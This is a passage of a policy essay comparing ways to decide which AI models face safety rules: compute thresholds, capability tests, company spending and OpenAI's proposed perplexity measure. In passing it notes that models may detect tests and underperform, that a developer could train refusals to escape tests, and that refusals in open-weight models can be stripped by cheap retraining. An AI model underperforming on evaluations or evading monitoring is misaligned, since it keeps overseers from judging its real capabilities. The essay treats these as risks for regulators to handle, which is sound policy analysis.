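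A model's training compute total leaves out some of the computation that makes it capable. Developers often exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, although it largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early and very small example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Developers also use compute to train separate reward models and to generate training text with existing models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this kind of computation, but President Biden's executive order did not.

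A model can also become more capable after training ends. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model tools for writing and running software. These tools make the model much more useful to programmers and hackers without changing its training compute.

Developers also have reasons to use less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies facing American export controls have to use limited compute efficiently, and they often publish their methods. Richer companies can use the same methods to stay below a threshold. However, falling below a threshold isn't necessarily a deliberate attempt to avoid the law. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, but this doesn't suggest that Anthropic was trying to avoid the law.

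A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be well behind the best of their time.

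Most of these criticisms do not support lighter rules for small models. Distillation, reasoning training and tools all make a low-compute model more capable than one would expect from its compute, which is a reason to examine more small models.

### What a filter has to get right

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still favour a threshold, because it is only a filter for selecting which models to examine. Epoch AI agrees that compute could still serve this purpose, since the developers that spend the most on compute will probably continue to produce the most capable models.

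Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A threshold that selects 50 models for testing, including 19 of the dangerous ones, avoids 950 tests and misses one dangerous model. Developers test 31 harmless models unnecessarily, but the tests clear them. Now suppose that better training methods move nine more of the dangerous models below the threshold. It then misses ten dangerous models, and testing the models above it will not find them, however careful the tests are.

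The filter argument is therefore a much better defense of a threshold that is too low than of one that is too high. Transformer's article relied on the most advanced language models always having used the most compute. That is less certain now that some of Anthropic's leading models have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, although they may still have used more than nearly all other models.

Transformer suggests counting other kinds of computation toward the total, or also covering any model about as capable as those above the threshold. Some versions of SB 1047 did the latter. But a developer can't tell how capable a model is without testing it, so a start-up might have to run the tests just to find out whether the law required them.

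### Anthropic's lower threshold and Sacks's objection

Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix. A bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October 2026 would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

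The following month, Anthropic's chief executive called for federal law to include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Duties like these would take a far larger share of a small company's income than publishing a safety framework would.

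Sacks repeated the objection on November 30. He estimated the leading models' compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones, which would help the current leaders.

The cost of training partly supports this argument. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁷ FLOP about $1.4 billion. A well-funded start-up can afford the smaller run but not the larger one, and as chips improve, more companies will be able to afford a run of a given size.

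But Sacks's comparison assumes that frontier models typically use 10²⁷ FLOP. If some of the most capable Claude models used less than 10²⁶, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss those models, and lowering it to 10²⁵ might catch them along with many weaker ones. The EU already uses 10²⁵, so American companies that sell such models in Europe already have to meet similar duties there.

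A law can also use revenue alongside compute to determine which companies it covers. California applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Congress could combine a similar test with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A start-up would then be exempt from the most expensive duties until it grew, but it can build a dangerous model before it earns much money.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather make companies pay for the harm their products cause than have the government approve models in advance. Liability doesn't require defining a frontier model, and it gives developers of small and large models the same reason to be careful. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that judges could still treat a large amount of compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. However,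 a court can order compensation only after the harm, and a start-up whose model caused a billion dollars of damage couldn't pay for it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes defining frontier models by what they can do. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on the abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. The body would consult companies and update the definition regularly. Two equally capable models would then face the same rules, even if one had been trained with a tenth of the compute.

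The proposal comes close to what the laws are meant to measure. Transformer's main objection is that a law with no compute threshold would require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no danger. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford these tests. The same objection applies to Sacks's concern about the 10²⁵ threshold, since testing every model's capabilities could burden far more small firms than that threshold would.

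Cheaper automated tests could come first, with expert testing only for models that do well on them. Anthropic relied on automated tests alone for Haiku 4.5. The government could also exempt copies and minor variations of models it has already tested.

Which version testers use matters more for small models with good safety training. The released version of gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on one biology test only because it refused to answer. If the law required tests only of released models, a developer could escape it by teaching a capable model to refuse. To prevent this, testers would have to remove the refusals first or require the developer to supply a version without them.

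Capability tests can also underestimate a model if it detects the test and underperforms, or if the testers lack the right tools. The tests require a finished model, so they can't replace the early warning that a compute estimate provides. A developer could forecast a model's abilities before training, as the EU allows, but officials would find a forecast harder to check than a count of chips and training hours.

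### Regulating companies

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models. The law might apply to a company based on its annual spending on AI research and development. Epoch AI also lists regulating organisations as an option, partly because officials would no longer have to decide which kinds of computation to count.

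A rule about the company would suit failures that come from how it works, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own testing. Such a rule could require secure test environments and incident reports for all the company's models, whatever their compute. It would also cover Anthropic's models both above and below California's compute threshold.

A spending threshold would do less about small organisations with dangerous models, such as a research institute that trains a biology model like Evo 2 or a start-up that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. Regulators can use spending to identify the companies that need good internal controls, but they would need another way to find dangerous models elsewhere.

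A company rule can also require too much testing of a harmless product. If a large developer also made a 1-billion-parameter model for correcting spelling, testing it for help with biological weapons would make little sense. The law would have to let the company or its regulator decide which models needed serious testing, and they would again face the problem of choosing a filter.

### OpenAI's perplexity measure

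In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how much computation went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The usual definition starts from the probability, p, that a model gave to each token that actually came next:

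log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower values mean better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because models are pretrained to reduce it.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI said a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expected further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

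Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His aim was to slow development, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which models to examine. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions with half the computation, the model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would stay the same. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) favoured perplexity over compute for this reason.

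Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details.

The first problem is that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's own score for general capability.

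| OpenAI model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz argues that most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, must have come from later training, because OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between them. A regulator who measured only loss would have seen hardly any of that progress.

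Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their figures look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text less well but could still be extremely capable. Compute is harder to disguise because chips, electricity use and bills are evidence of it.

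Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that developers could use the time gained by a limit on pretraining to find better training methods.

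Comparing companies would also be difficult, because the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, and both differ between companies. A legal threshold would need one secret set of test text and one scoring method. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty of comparing companies and the problem of progress outside pretraining. They concluded that limits on perplexity would be useful, but less so than other ways of slowing development.

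Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall capability after training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Combining these is more convincing than using either kind of measure alone, because a developer that disguised its pretraining loss would still have to explain a very capable finished model. It would also cost more, so it is better suited to a few leading companies than to every developer.

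### Three imagined models

To compare these triggers, suppose a start-up publishes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and taught to refuse almost every harmful request. Training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

To make the second model, someone downloads the first and removes its refusals by training it on 100 million tokens, which adds 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The third model comes from a large company, which distils it from a much larger model and trains it to reason. It is nearly as capable as the best models available, and its own training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU might also count the compute used to generate the larger model's answers. If the larger model uses 1 trillion parameters per token, generating 1 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would bring the total to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only half the EU's threshold.

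The table shows which models each trigger would select for examination.

| Trigger | Small model that refuses | Same model without refusals | Distilled model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | No |
| Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | No |
| Danger test on the released version | No | If it knows enough | Only if it answers |
| Danger test with refusals removed | If it knows enough | If it knows enough | Yes |
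| High company spending | No | No | Yes |
| Low perplexity | No | No | Probably not |

Triggers based on compute, company spending or perplexity give the same result for the first two models, although one refuses harmful requests and the other answers them. The two should get the same result when the question is whether publishing the parameters is dangerous, because anyone who has the first model can make the second. Only the test on released versions can distinguish them, and it would do so by clearing the first model, which someone could make dangerous in an afternoon.

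The distilled model is the more serious problem for compute thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't cover it, and a perplexity threshold probably wouldn't either, because much of the model's ability comes from reasoning training. The EU could designate it individually, but officials would first have to notice it. A threshold based on company spending covers it only because a large company made it. If a start-up had distilled the same model from answers it bought from a larger company's service, only a capability test would reliably identify it.

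No trigger in the table is both cheap to apply and reliable for all three models. A law could use company spending and a fairly low compute threshold to choose most of the models to test, and let officials add others after a short automated test. This approach would still miss some models, particularly those their makers never announced.

### The case for exempting small, well-trained models

The developer of the first model might still object to being tested. It spent time and money on safety, and its model may behave better than a large model that a careless company released. The argument for an exemption has four premises:

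1. Targeted training can change a model's safety more than a large difference in size does.
2. The law should place duties on models according to how much harm they are likely to do.
3. A regulator can tell when a developer has trained a model well.
4. The benefits of that training will last for as long as people use the model.

The first premise is true of some kinds of safety, as the InstructGPT experiments suggested. Amodei, who wants much stricter rules, also says that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it. But the premise doesn't favour small models, because developers of large models can use the same methods.

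The second is reasonable, but the laws with compute thresholds are mainly about catastrophic harm. For an open-weight model, the right measure is therefore worst-case capability, which refusal training doesn't change. For a closed model, the developer's safeguards deserve more weight, because users can't freely retrain the model.

Checking the training is possible but difficult. A small model can score well on safety tests because it isn't capable enough to follow the attacks, because it refuses harmless requests too, or because the test questions were in its training data. To rule these out, a regulator would need new questions, harmless prompts and a version of the model without refusals. A developer would therefore have to go through most of the usual scrutiny to prove that its model deserves an exemption.

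The fourth premise is the weakest for open-weight models. Retraining can remove refusals with little effort and restore filtered knowledge with more. An exemption would stay in force even though thousands of copies might lack the feature that justified it.

An exemption might also do little for the developers who most deserve it, because most small models already use too little compute to reach a threshold. A small model could cross the EU's threshold only after an extremely long training run, which would probably make it unusually capable and the kind of model a regulator should want to test. The exemption would matter more if California set standards for every AI company, as its agency recommended in November.

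The best argument for an exemption is that it would reward developers for safety work that the law doesn't currently require. Without a reward, a company may skip good safety training to save money. But a regulator can reward the work without giving up the right to examine the model. It could accept safety training as one way of meeting a developer's duties, as the EU does, or test a closed model less often if its safeguards held up in earlier tests. For open-weight models, it could give credit for filtering if testers had tried to restore the missing knowledge and found that doing so was expensive.

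Many small models should still be exempt from the heavier duties because they know too little to help cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker removes their safeguards. Anthropic used this reasoning when it gave Haiku 4.5 a lighter safety standard. The exemption should end when a later version becomes more capable, or when someone shows that cheap retraining can make the current model dangerous.
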